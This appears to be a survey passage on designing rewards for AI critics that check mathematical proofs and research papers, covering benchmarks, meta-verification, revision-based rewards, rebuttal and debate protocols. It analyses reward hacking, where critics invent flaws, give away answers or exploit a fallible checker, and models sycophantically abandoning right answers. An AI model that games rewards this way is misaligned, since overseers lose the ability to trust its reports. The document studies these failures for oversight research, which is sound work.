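Grading only the verdicts would give A and B full marks. But an author who checked B's objection would find that 30 − 19 is indeed 11 and reasonably dismiss it. C correctly identified the wrong step in the flawed version but also reported an error in the correct version.

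### How experts labelled PRM800K and ProcessBench

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that OpenAI collected to train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. People marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but no worked solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step.

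To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, so they could disagree on up to seven.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level. The critic must identify the earliest wrong step or say that there is none.

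Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and kept the solution only if three of them gave the same answer. About 30% of the solutions failed this test. Even among those that passed, the first three experts often disagreed:

| Source of problems | First three agreed on flawed solutions | First three agreed on correct solutions |
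|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The ProcessBench team gave its expert annotators reference solutions after they hesitated over hard problems. The experts' agreement on the first wrong step in the dataset is partly due to the team discarding cases where they couldn't agree.

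Some disagreements about the first wrong step arise over steps that are true but that the solution never justifies. The labels in *LeanPRM* (2026) mark such a step as the first error, while ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. A critic trained on the stricter labels will therefore object too early by ProcessBench's standard. *LeanPRM* suggests that this explains most of its critic's shortfall on ProcessBench, but doesn't test this explanation. A designer should settle the convention before rewarding critics, or critics will lose rewards for following a different one.

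Checking only the final answer can miss errors in the steps. Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% of those for grade-school problems contained an error, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH problems. A critic rewarded for approving every solution with the right answer would learn to overlook these errors.

### The score, and what it hides

ProcessBench combines two accuracies by taking their harmonic mean:

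score = 2 × F × C / (F + C)

F is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the exact first wrong step, and C is the share of correct solutions it passes. With F = 70% and C = 90%, the score is about 79%. A critic that always objects scores zero because C = 0, however many errors it locates, and a critic that never objects scores zero because F = 0.

Two small models came close to these extremes on the Omni-MATH problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.0% of the errors but passed only 0.8% of the correct solutions, for a score of 1.6%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct passed 98.3% of the correct solutions but located only 0.9% of the errors, for a score of 1.8%.

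Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, but it differs from the usual F1, which combines precision and recall. Their score doesn't depend on how common errors are, so a critic can still score 79% when errors are rare and most of its objections are false alarms.

The score is also computed over a whole test set, so a developer can't use it to reward a single answer. The obvious reward is 1 for naming the right step, or for correctly answering "no error", and 0 for anything else. A critic then maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most likely. Suppose it puts 40% on "no error", 35% on step 3 and 25% on step 5. It will answer "no error", although it thinks there is a 60% chance that the solution is flawed. A designer who wants to know that probability should ask for it separately and reward the answer with a proper scoring rule.

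### Results since 2024

When ProcessBench came out in December 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9% across its four problem sets, the open model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5% and GPT-4o 61.9%. The existing open process reward models scored between 26.6% and 42.1%. Developers had trained some of these on automatic labels, which rate a step by how often a model continuing from that step reaches the right answer. A similar model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5%.

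ProcessBench is probably close to saturated for frontier models, given how well o1-mini did on it in 2024. It's still useful for comparing specialised reward models, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) does. But its solutions come from open models of 2024 or earlier, and a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for more than a short answer. Labelling the 1,860 steps took over 500 hours. At finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3%, down from 78.3% on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5%, down from 58.0%. The weaker critics marked nearly every step as correct.

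The first error in a long proof may be a slip in notation that comes well before the mistake that invalidates the argument, so finding the first error isn't always the right goal. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read 888 proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones. A critic gets full credit for rejecting a proof only if its account of the errors also matches the experts'.

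On both tests, models judged whether a solution was sound better than they could say what was wrong with it. All the figures below are harmonic means of the same kind:

| Test | Critic | Verdict only | Error must match too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Hard2Verify | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5% | 52.5% |
| AdvancedMathBench | GPT-5.5 | 76.0% | 64.9% |
| AdvancedMathBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1% | 65.1% |
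| AdvancedMathBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 51.0% |

Part of the gap on Hard2Verify comes from how the team posed the question. When Pandit and colleagues had the models label every step and took the first one marked wrong, GPT-5's score for locating the first error rose to 75.7% and Gemini's to 62.8%. The same change lowered the score of a weaker model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2% to 33.6%. Longer reasoning also helped, but taking a majority vote among many short attempts by one small model didn't.

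The best 2026 result on locating first errors comes from a critic with formal tools. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each step into smaller moves and has GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each move is. It then translates the earliest suspicious moves into Lean and tries to prove them. It counts the result as evidence only if the Lean statement still matches the original claim. Splitting the steps matters because a prover can otherwise skip the mistake. If a proof goes from a to b, then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show either move was valid.

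GPT-5.4 alone correctly identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, for 72.3% of 350 olympiad problems and 75.0% of 200 university problems. With the Lean evidence, it reached 81.4% and 84.5%. These are accuracies, so they aren't comparable with the harmonic means above.

The harder tests were not saturated in the summer of 2026, though models released since then may do better.

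### The errors that remain

Lenient critics tend to accept claims that are only partly proved. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but showed it for only one input, and Seed-OSS-36B approved the step. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B approved that too.

Strict critics sometimes reject valid proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench, and in 94 of these it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a real error. It also accepted 112 invalid proofs. About two-thirds of those contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and another 22% had structural faults, such as an incomplete argument. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

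Near the research frontier, critics also lack background knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a critic that failed to confirm three valid proofs from a set of 21 because it didn't know properties that specialists take for granted. It also accepted some flawed proofs in the set because their false mathematics was unfamiliar to it and looked rigorous. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that a single false assertion can leave every later step locally valid, so nothing on the surface looks wrong.

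### From solutions to research papers

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* comes closest to measuring transfer, since it applies one method to both competition solutions and research papers. A model rewrites a proof as separate blocks, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block on its own. In one solution, an early result was that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later step relied on this to conclude that all the nonzero members have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The critic caught the error when both statements appeared in the same block.

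With GPT-5.4 mini and eight runs per proof, this method found about 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. On 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error, it missed roughly 40% of the known errors and flagged several other places in each paper. Some of those places may contain real errors that the authors never announced.

The drop from 90% to about 60% is probably not a clean estimate of how much worse a critic does on research papers. Hard2Verify counts every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, which gives the critic several chances to notice it, while the errors in the papers are ones their authors had missed. But the paper test is lenient in one respect, because a critic gets credit for naming the right lemma even if the critic's reason is wrong.

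A third test does require the critic to give the right reason. It uses 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians acting as referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 with the block method found 66% of these errors in a single run, and 77% of its objections were right. Without the blocks, it found 54% with almost the same precision. The result is respectable for hard material, but the team kept only proofs on which the referees agreed.

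The results so far come from mathematics, but Lightman and colleagues also tested their reward model on recent school science exams by having it pick the best of 100 answers to each question. It chose correctly on 80.0% of the chemistry questions, compared with 71.7% for picking the most common answer. In physics the figures were 86.7% and 82.2%. These are small sets of exam questions, and choosing an answer is different from finding an error. Lightman and colleagues say it is unknown how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

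Son and colleagues' benchmark of errors in published papers gives some reason for doubt, since o3 was much better at finding errors in equations and proofs than errors of other kinds. *PRO-Step* (2026) hints that the labels themselves may also be unreliable. It grades the steps of a system that answers questions by searching for documents. An audit found near-perfect agreement on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82) but very little on steps of reasoning (0.12). However, the graders judged whether a step was useful, not whether it was valid.

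Research papers also differ from solutions in structure. The leak in the invented paper about method A has no first wrong step. The paper can describe the training data and the test accurately and report both scores correctly. The mistake is that the training and test items overlap, and it undermines a claim in the abstract, which comes before any of those passages. When a paper lacks a size-matched comparison, no particular sentence is faulty. And if a study assumes that employees answered a survey honestly, experts may never agree on whether that is an error, and ProcessBench would have discarded such a case.

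A designer can adapt the scoring to some of this. For each error in a paper, the answer key should record the claim it damages and every place where a critic could reasonably locate it. For an omission, those places include the claim itself. A critic that reports the overlap should get full credit whether it cites the data section or the results table. It also helps to report recall separately for errors in a single passage, errors that span several passages, and omissions. A critic trained on mathematics may do well only on the first group, and an overall average could hide this.

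## Rewarding the critic's reasons as well as its verdict

A critic can correctly reject a flawed proof for a false reason. Critic B did this when it blamed step 4 of the football and tennis solution for a mistake in step 3, and models sometimes did it in Kong and colleagues' tests. If a developer rewards only the verdict, a critic can earn the full reward with an invented flaw, and training reinforces false reasons along with true ones.

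This loophole exists only for flawed work. On a sound proof, a critic that invents an error also gets the verdict wrong and loses the reward. A critic therefore has the most incentive to invent an error when it is fairly sure the proof is flawed but can't find the flaw.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards an analysis

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical language. Its critic, which they call a verifier, reads a problem and a proof, lists any issues, and gives one of three scores:

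- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or critical gaps

The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. They first trained the verifier with this reward:

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

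Here s is the expert's score and s′ is the verifier's. R_format is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. If the expert scores a proof 0 and the verifier scores it 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

Nothing in this formula depends on which issues the verifier lists. Shao and colleagues recognised that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof while making up the flaw. Their remedy is meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported issues exist and justify the score:

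1. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. The team trained another model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings.
3. They trained the verifier again, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating: R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

Under the written rules, an analysis gets 1 if all the defects it reports are valid, its wording is accurate, and the score it gives matches those defects. It gets 0 if all the defects are unfounded, and 0.5 in every other case.

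### An invented flaw under both rewards

Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because of one fatal error. If the meta-verifier applies its rules correctly, the verifier's possible reports earn these rewards:

| Reported | Score given | Reward for the verdict only | R_meta | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented error | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The real error and an invented one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
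| No error | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No error, but a low score anyway | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a gap in the rules as written. A verifier that names no defect can still earn half the reward by giving a low score, because the mismatch only lowers R_meta to 0.5. A designer could close the gap by requiring at least one confirmed defect for any score below 1. Some designers might prefer to leave it open, since it gives partial credit to a critic that correctly suspects an error but can't locate it.

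R_meta is 1 in the fourth row because the meta-verifier must accept any analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof has obvious errors. R_meta therefore discourages only invented flaws. R_score penalizes missed flaws, which requires a trustworthy score to compare against.

The combined reward also gives no extra credit for completeness. If a proof has three fatal errors, a verifier that reports one gets the same reward as a verifier that reports all three. Reporting one error may be enough to reject a proof, but authors revising a paper would want the full list.

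Rewarding completeness can encourage excessive or repeated criticism. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the developers rewarded a model for the share of human criticisms that its critique covered, and it learned to produce far too many criticisms. When they tried rewards that included an F1 score, the model repeated identical criticisms after long training. They then told the grader to check for repetition first.

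### Evidence that checking the reasons helps

After Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses the meta-verifier rated highly. Some of the rise may therefore come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes. The verifier is unlikely to have just approved more proofs, because its scores stayed accurate, but it may have stopped mentioning minor defects when its confidence was low.

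Kong and colleagues provide a more independent comparison. They trained a verifier with each kind of reward and tested it on 94 new proofs that experts had labelled:

| Training | Accuracy on valid proofs | Accuracy on invalid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for the verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |

Rewarding the reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, but the gain of 4.8 points amounts to fewer than five proofs here, so it could easily be chance. Both rewards also made the verifier reject more valid proofs. Kong and colleagues reversed this mainly by adding repaired, correct proofs to the training data.

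DeepSeek's team also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks each analysis that reports a problem. An analysis counts as valid if most checks confirm it. The proof is labelled with the lowest score it received if enough of the analyses that gave that score are valid. If the checks confirm no problems, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

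In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with experts' judgments but don't give a figure.

The same idea applies to self-review. When the proof-writing model was asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was therefore split, with 76% for the proof and 24% for the self-assessment. A fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model admits the flaw accurately, and nothing if it claims the proof is correct. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1, so the model still does best by fixing the flaw.

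### Rewarding a critique for the revision that follows

Meta-verification requires experts to rate analyses. A developer can avoid the need for ratings by giving the critique to the model that wrote the answer, asking it to revise, and rewarding the critic if the new answer is right. This method requires only a set of questions with known answers.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried three versions of this reward on grade-school mathematics, using the small model Qwen2.5-3B:

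| Original answer → revised answer | Reward for a correct revision | Reward for the change | Reward weighted towards corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rewards produced conservative critics, which protected right answers but didn't get many more wrong ones fixed. The third produced an aggressive critic, which got more wrong answers fixed but didn't protect the right ones. Each reward made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind.

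A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that approving an answer leaves it unchanged, while objecting fixes a wrong answer half the time and always spoils a right one. If the critic thinks the answer is wrong with probability p, the first reward gives it an average of 1 − p for approving and 0.5p for objecting, so objecting has the higher average reward only when p is above 67%. The second reward has the same threshold, because it only subtracts the correctness of the original answer, which the critic can't change. The third reward gives an average of only 0.2(1 − p) for approving, which lowers the threshold to 29%.

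Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, they reward the critic only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, they reward correct revisions, retain the verdict reward with a weight of 0.2, and penalise the critic for drifting far from its first-stage behaviour.

On competition mathematics, the answering model got 36.9% of problems right without a critic. With a critic from an earlier method, trained on revisions alone, it got 46.1% right, and the critic's verdicts were right 69.3% of the time. Critique-RL raised these figures to 48.6% and 82.8%. Skipping its first stage lowered them to 47.6% and 79.7%, so the two-stage order helps modestly.

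The first stage brings back the original loophole, because a critic can still earn the full reward by giving an invented reason for a correct verdict. The second stage may make this less common, since a real flaw is usually more useful for revision than an invented one. *RefCritic* (2025) similarly combines rewards for verdicts and revisions, and reports that its critic could identify wrong steps on ProcessBench without training on step labels. Such rewards can therefore improve a critic's reasons without anyone having to rate those reasons.

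### ReCrit's four cases

A revision also depends on the model that receives the criticism. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains that model instead of the critic. The model answers a multiple-choice science question, receives a comment, and answers again. The comments are templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check, or express agreement, regardless of whether the answer is right.

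| Case | First answer → second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong → right | 1.0 |
| Robustness | Right → right | 0.6 |
| Sycophancy | Right → wrong | −1.0 |
| Boundary | Wrong → wrong | −0.1 |

"Sycophancy" here means giving up a right answer under criticism. "Boundary" covers questions that may be too hard for the model. When the first answer is right, keeping it earns 1.6 more than abandoning it, and when it is wrong, fixing it earns 1.1 more than failing to. The reward therefore gives a somewhat stronger incentive to keep right answers than to fix wrong ones.

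When rewarded only for its final answer, Qwen3.5-9B repaired 3.9% of its answers after criticism and spoiled 3.7%, so the criticism barely improved its accuracy overall. With the four-case reward and extra weight on the second answer, it repaired 8.1% and spoiled 1.7%. The penalty for staying wrong has to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased repairs from 3.5% to 5.1%, but at 0.4 the model repaired fewer answers and spoiled more.

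### When a bad critique precedes a good revision

ReCrit's templates contain no information about the question, so they can't identify an error. Yet the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, repaired 22.8% of its answers to earth-science questions after reading these templates, and spoiled only 3.6%. These figures include a final module that chooses the answer to score. If a developer trained a critic by rewarding revisions from such a model, the critic would earn plenty of reward for writing "Please check your reasoning" without identifying an error.

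A false critique can also lead to a correct revision. Critic B's false objection, "Step 4 is wrong, because the answer is 4", gives away the right answer, which the other model can adopt or work backwards from to find the missing pupils. A critic rewarded for revisions may learn to solve the problem itself and give the answer instead of finding the mistake.

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had the small model Phi-4-mini criticise answers by the larger Phi-4. They also gave Phi-4 deliberately bad critiques, where possible choosing ones after which a right answer had become wrong. On an instruction-following test, at least one of Phi-4's 16 answers was right for 77.8% of prompts without critiques and 88.0% with the bad critiques. On hard science questions, the bad critiques made almost no difference (83.8% without and 83.3% with them).

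Phi-4 got a chance to revise only when it received a critique, so its gain on the first test may come from the second attempt rather than from useful advice in the bad critiques. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tests this by comparing feedback with unguided retries. After ten attempts, accuracy with a model's feedback on its own answers ranged from 1.2 points lower to 8.7 points higher than with unguided retries, depending on the task. Feedback from the best available teacher added 9.2 to 16.6 points.

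A valid critique can also go unrewarded. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which models kept their wrong answers even after a critic with access to the correct answers gave them targeted critiques. Rewarding the critic based on whether the model revises its answer would penalise the critic when the model fails to use a valid critique.

Jin and colleagues respond with a filter that keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. This should remove "Please check your reasoning" if the grader is strict about relevance. It might not remove the false objection to step 4, which is about the right problem and useful. To exclude that objection, the grader would have to check whether the alleged error exists, as meta-verification does.

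The designer could also reward only the improvement over an unguided retry. If 60% of revisions are correct after a simple request to check the answer and 75% are correct after the critique, the critique earns 0.15. This removes the reward for generic comments, but the critic can still earn a reward by giving away the answer.

A more basic problem with basing rewards on revision is that research papers seldom have a known answer to compare the revised version with. In the invented paper about method A, it is much easier to check whether 400 test items leaked than to decide whether the rewritten paper is right.

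### What checks the meta-verifier

A meta-verifier is another model that can be wrong. The reason to use one is that checking a stated flaw should be easier than finding it. If a critic reports that step 3 omits the seven pupils who play both sports, the meta-verifier can check this using only step 3 and the question.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a related idea on 32 graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions directly, some first compared two people's solutions, and some also compared two critiques of those solutions. On school mathematics, their accuracy was 66.3%, 82.5% and 90.6% respectively.

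Later participants benefited from more people's work, so Wen and colleagues also compared the stages at equal total effort by taking majority votes. The gains shrank. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 81.8% to 86.6% and then to 90.6%. On civil-service questions, it rose only 2.3 points from the first stage to the last, or less than two of the 64 questions. The participants also had to choose an answer, which isn't quite the same as judging whether an objection is true.

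The advantage probably disappears when an objection says that something is missing. The meta-verifier has to read the whole proof to check the objection "the proof never shows that the sequence is bounded". The false complaint about the baseline's training looks reasonable until someone finds the relevant appendix. Gaps in specialist knowledge can also mislead a checker, as they mislead critics.

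Critics and checkers may also miss the same errors. When Wen and colleagues gave models two wrong solutions to compare, Gemma 2 9B recovered the right answer only 13.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 14B only 1.1%. At the next level, where the models compared critiques, the figures were 4.8% and 1.6%. These are small, old models, and current ones may well do better, but an extra layer of checking doesn't guarantee an independent judgment.

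DeepSeek's final verifier was trained both to criticise proofs and to check criticisms. Repeating the analysis helps when the model misses a flaw by chance. If each analysis has an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw, eight analyses have a 94% chance of finding it at least once. But if the model can't recognise that kind of flaw, all eight will miss it. The meta-verifier won't flag the omission, and the automatic procedure will label the proof correct. The next verifier will then learn to approve similar proofs.

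Kong and colleagues found that repeated checking helped their system catch invalid proofs. When the system accepted a proof only if all eight passes approved it, accuracy on invalid proofs rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while accuracy on valid ones fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The remaining 15% of invalid proofs got through all eight passes.

Even an accurate meta-verifier leaves some incentive to invent flaws. Suppose a critic can't find an error but thinks there is a probability p that the proof is fatally flawed, and that otherwise it is sound. Approving the proof earns 1 − p on average under DeepSeek's reward. Inventing an error earns pe, where e is the chance that the meta-verifier accepts the invention. Inventing therefore pays better than approving when:

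p > 1 / (1 + e)

Rewarding the verdict alone is equivalent to setting e, the share of invented errors that the meta-verifier accepts, to 1. A critic that can't find an error then gets more expected reward by inventing one whenever the work is more than 50% likely to be flawed. If the meta-verifier accepts 10% of invented errors, that threshold rises to 91%. Training will then reinforce the invented errors that it accepts, so e may grow unless the developer keeps testing the meta-verifier.

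The developer can test the grader that checks the critic's objections by giving it a mix of valid and invented objections that experts have already judged, and recording how many of each it accepts. New samples should come from the latest critic, because its invented objections may differ from those of earlier versions. Some objections should claim that something is missing, since these are probably the hardest to check.

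A meta-verifier is more reliable when it has an answer key. Kong and colleagues gave their meta-verifier the experts' account of each proof's errors, and it agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. Planting errors in research papers can provide a similar key, though a person should still read a sample of the objections that don't match it.

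## Letting the author answer: rebuttal and debate

An author usually knows a paper better than any critic or meta-verifier. Suppose a critic objects that a paper's baseline had only half the training steps. The author can cite the appendix that reports equal training, and the adjudicator only has to read that passage. Replies help most when an objection claims that something is missing, because those objections are hard for a meta-verifier to check.

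A reply also lets the critic withdraw. Suppose a critic scores 1 for a valid objection, −1 for a rejected one and −0.2 for a withdrawn one. Once the critic has seen the appendix, it does better to withdraw than to persist. If replies always reveal whether an objection is valid, a critic with confidence p gains from filing when p > 0.2/(1 + 0.2), or about 17%, compared with 50% without replies. Critics would then report more real errors, but authors would have to answer more false complaints. If withdrawal carried no penalty, the threshold would fall to zero and flooding would return.

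The drawback is that authors want even valid objections rejected. An author accused of leaking test items might reply that the team removed all duplicates, but the author could be mistaken or lying. The adjudicator therefore has to check the reply too.

### How DIAGPaper contests each weakness

In DIAGPaper (Zou et al., January 2026), reviewer and author agents discuss each alleged weakness separately. Each reviewer agent looks for one kind of problem, such as incomplete experiments. An author agent then reads the full paper, grades the weakness as fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and grades the strength of the evidence in the paper.

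The exchange stops if the author agent gives a well-supported answer that the reviewer agent can't counter, or if both agree that the weakness is partly valid. Otherwise it stops after three rounds, and the system drops the weakness if its combined score for validity and evidence is below 0.4. The team chose that cut-off using data on how real authors revised their papers after review.

For a paper on language models for antibodies, the reviewer agents raised 36 weaknesses, and the system kept 14. One reviewer agent complained that the authors hadn't tried other ways of pre-training their models. The author agent responded by citing the paper's reasons and experiments, and the complaint scored 0.32, so the system dropped it. Across all the test papers, the system kept about 40% of the weaknesses.

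DIAGPaper scored an F1 of 50.2 against human criticisms that area chairs had labelled valid. Removing the author agent lowered the score to 45.2, a bigger drop than removing any other component caused. But this F1 measures overlap in meaning with the human criticisms, so a valid point that no human raised lowers the score. Removing the author agent also removes the main check on the reviewer agents. The gain may therefore come from having a second agent look at each weakness rather than from the back-and-forth between agents.

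The author agent has access only to the paper. It could refute the complaint about training steps, but it couldn't check whether test items had leaked. It might even reject the valid objection about leakage because the authors wrote that their data was clean.

### The rewards for InternReviewer and InternAdvocate

DIAGPaper relies on prompts. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, instead trained a model for each side, using reviews and rebuttals from three machine-learning conferences. InternReviewer reads a paper and writes a review. InternAdvocate reads a paper and a review, and writes the authors' reply. Both can search an index of about 593,000 computer-science preprints. Their reward, published in August 2026, is the sum of four parts:

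- **Similarity to human text.** A scoring model compares the output with the review or rebuttal that a person wrote, for a reward between −2 and 2.
- **Format.** The output earns up to 1.5 for having the required sections and a length of 2,000 to 10,000 characters.
- **Search.** One or two focused searches earn 1, while skipping the search or searching too much costs points.
- **Citations.** The citations in the text must match the reference list, and every reference must match a paper in the log of the agent's searches. A single reference that isn't in the log incurs a penalty of 1.

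Su and colleagues describe this reward as objective because it doesn't rely on a model's rating of a review's quality. The search log is solid evidence that a cited paper exists and that the agent retrieved it, but it doesn't show that the paper supports the agent's point.

None of the four parts tests whether an objection is true. If a human reviewer had wrongly complained about the baseline's training, InternReviewer would earn reward for making the same complaint. InternAdvocate couldn't refute it by citing the appendix, because the team cut appendices from the input.

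Training greatly reduced invented references, but its effect on overall quality is less clear. Annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, but they also preferred the untrained starting model's reviews to human ones in 80%. The figures for rebuttals were 80% and 70%. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, so each may be based on as few as 20 comparisons. The team trained the two models separately and left training them against each other to future work.

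### Debate as a training game

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed "debate", a method of training AI systems against each other. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, a person or a weaker model judges which is right, and training rewards the winner. In the version closest to a critic scheme, one model (the author) gives an answer and the other (the critic) attacks it. If the author gets a share r of the judge's votes, its reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

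The proposal rests on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An author who defends a false claim has to defend everything that follows from it, while the critic only needs to find one flaw in the defence.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, the critic disputes one library call, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by checking the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

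Rebuttal and debate work only if the critic can find the flaw and the dispute narrows to a question the judge can answer. The judge must also answer it correctly instead of siding with the longer or more confident argument. The original proof that debate can work assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, the critic may be unable to find the flaw.

### When nobody can find the bad step

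Suppose an author argues for a false claim in 1,000 difficult steps, one of which is wrong. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is false, but if the rules make it challenge a particular step, it will probably pick a sound one and lose. The author may not know where the error is either. Beth Barnes described this problem, called an obfuscated argument, in 2020 after it arose naturally in debate experiments.

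An earlier remedy was to make the author write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check. That loses the main advantage of debate: the judge only has to look at the disputed part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead propose prover-estimator debate, which changes what each side has to do:

1. The author, or "prover", divides the claim into subclaims.
2. The critic, or "estimator", gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
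3. The author picks one subclaim and asserts that its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two sides then debate that subclaim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

The critic assigns probabilities to the author's steps and wins if the author can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. It no longer has to locate the bad step, because it can assign low probabilities to many steps and leave the author to defend those steps. A research scheme could use this idea to reward critics that suspect an error but can't say where it is.

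The method works for honest authors only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the main claim. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be right, and the critic rates each at 99% instead of 100%, the probability that the whole argument holds falls to 37%. The author will struggle to prove that any single 99% is too low. An argument that rests on many overlapping tests is more stable because it can still hold when a few of them fail.

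An honest author who can find one stable way to divide the claim into solvable subclaims can beat any critic. An honest critic using about as much computing power as a dishonest author beats that author on average, even if the argument is unstable. But a true claim loses if the author can find only unstable arguments for it, so the protocol will produce some false alarms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from false ones.

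These are mathematical results that assume people's answers to the smallest questions are correct. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the team has since corrected it.

### Experiments with human and model judges

Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from one adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reviews the earlier results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading questions. Later studies found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study found that when nothing was hidden, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

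Consultancy was often a weak baseline for debate because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites one set of human experiments in which many judges made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

For their own study, released in October 2026, Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose a statement, read the arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The team also ran the experiment with language models as judges:

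| Judge | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one-sided advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | Not tested |
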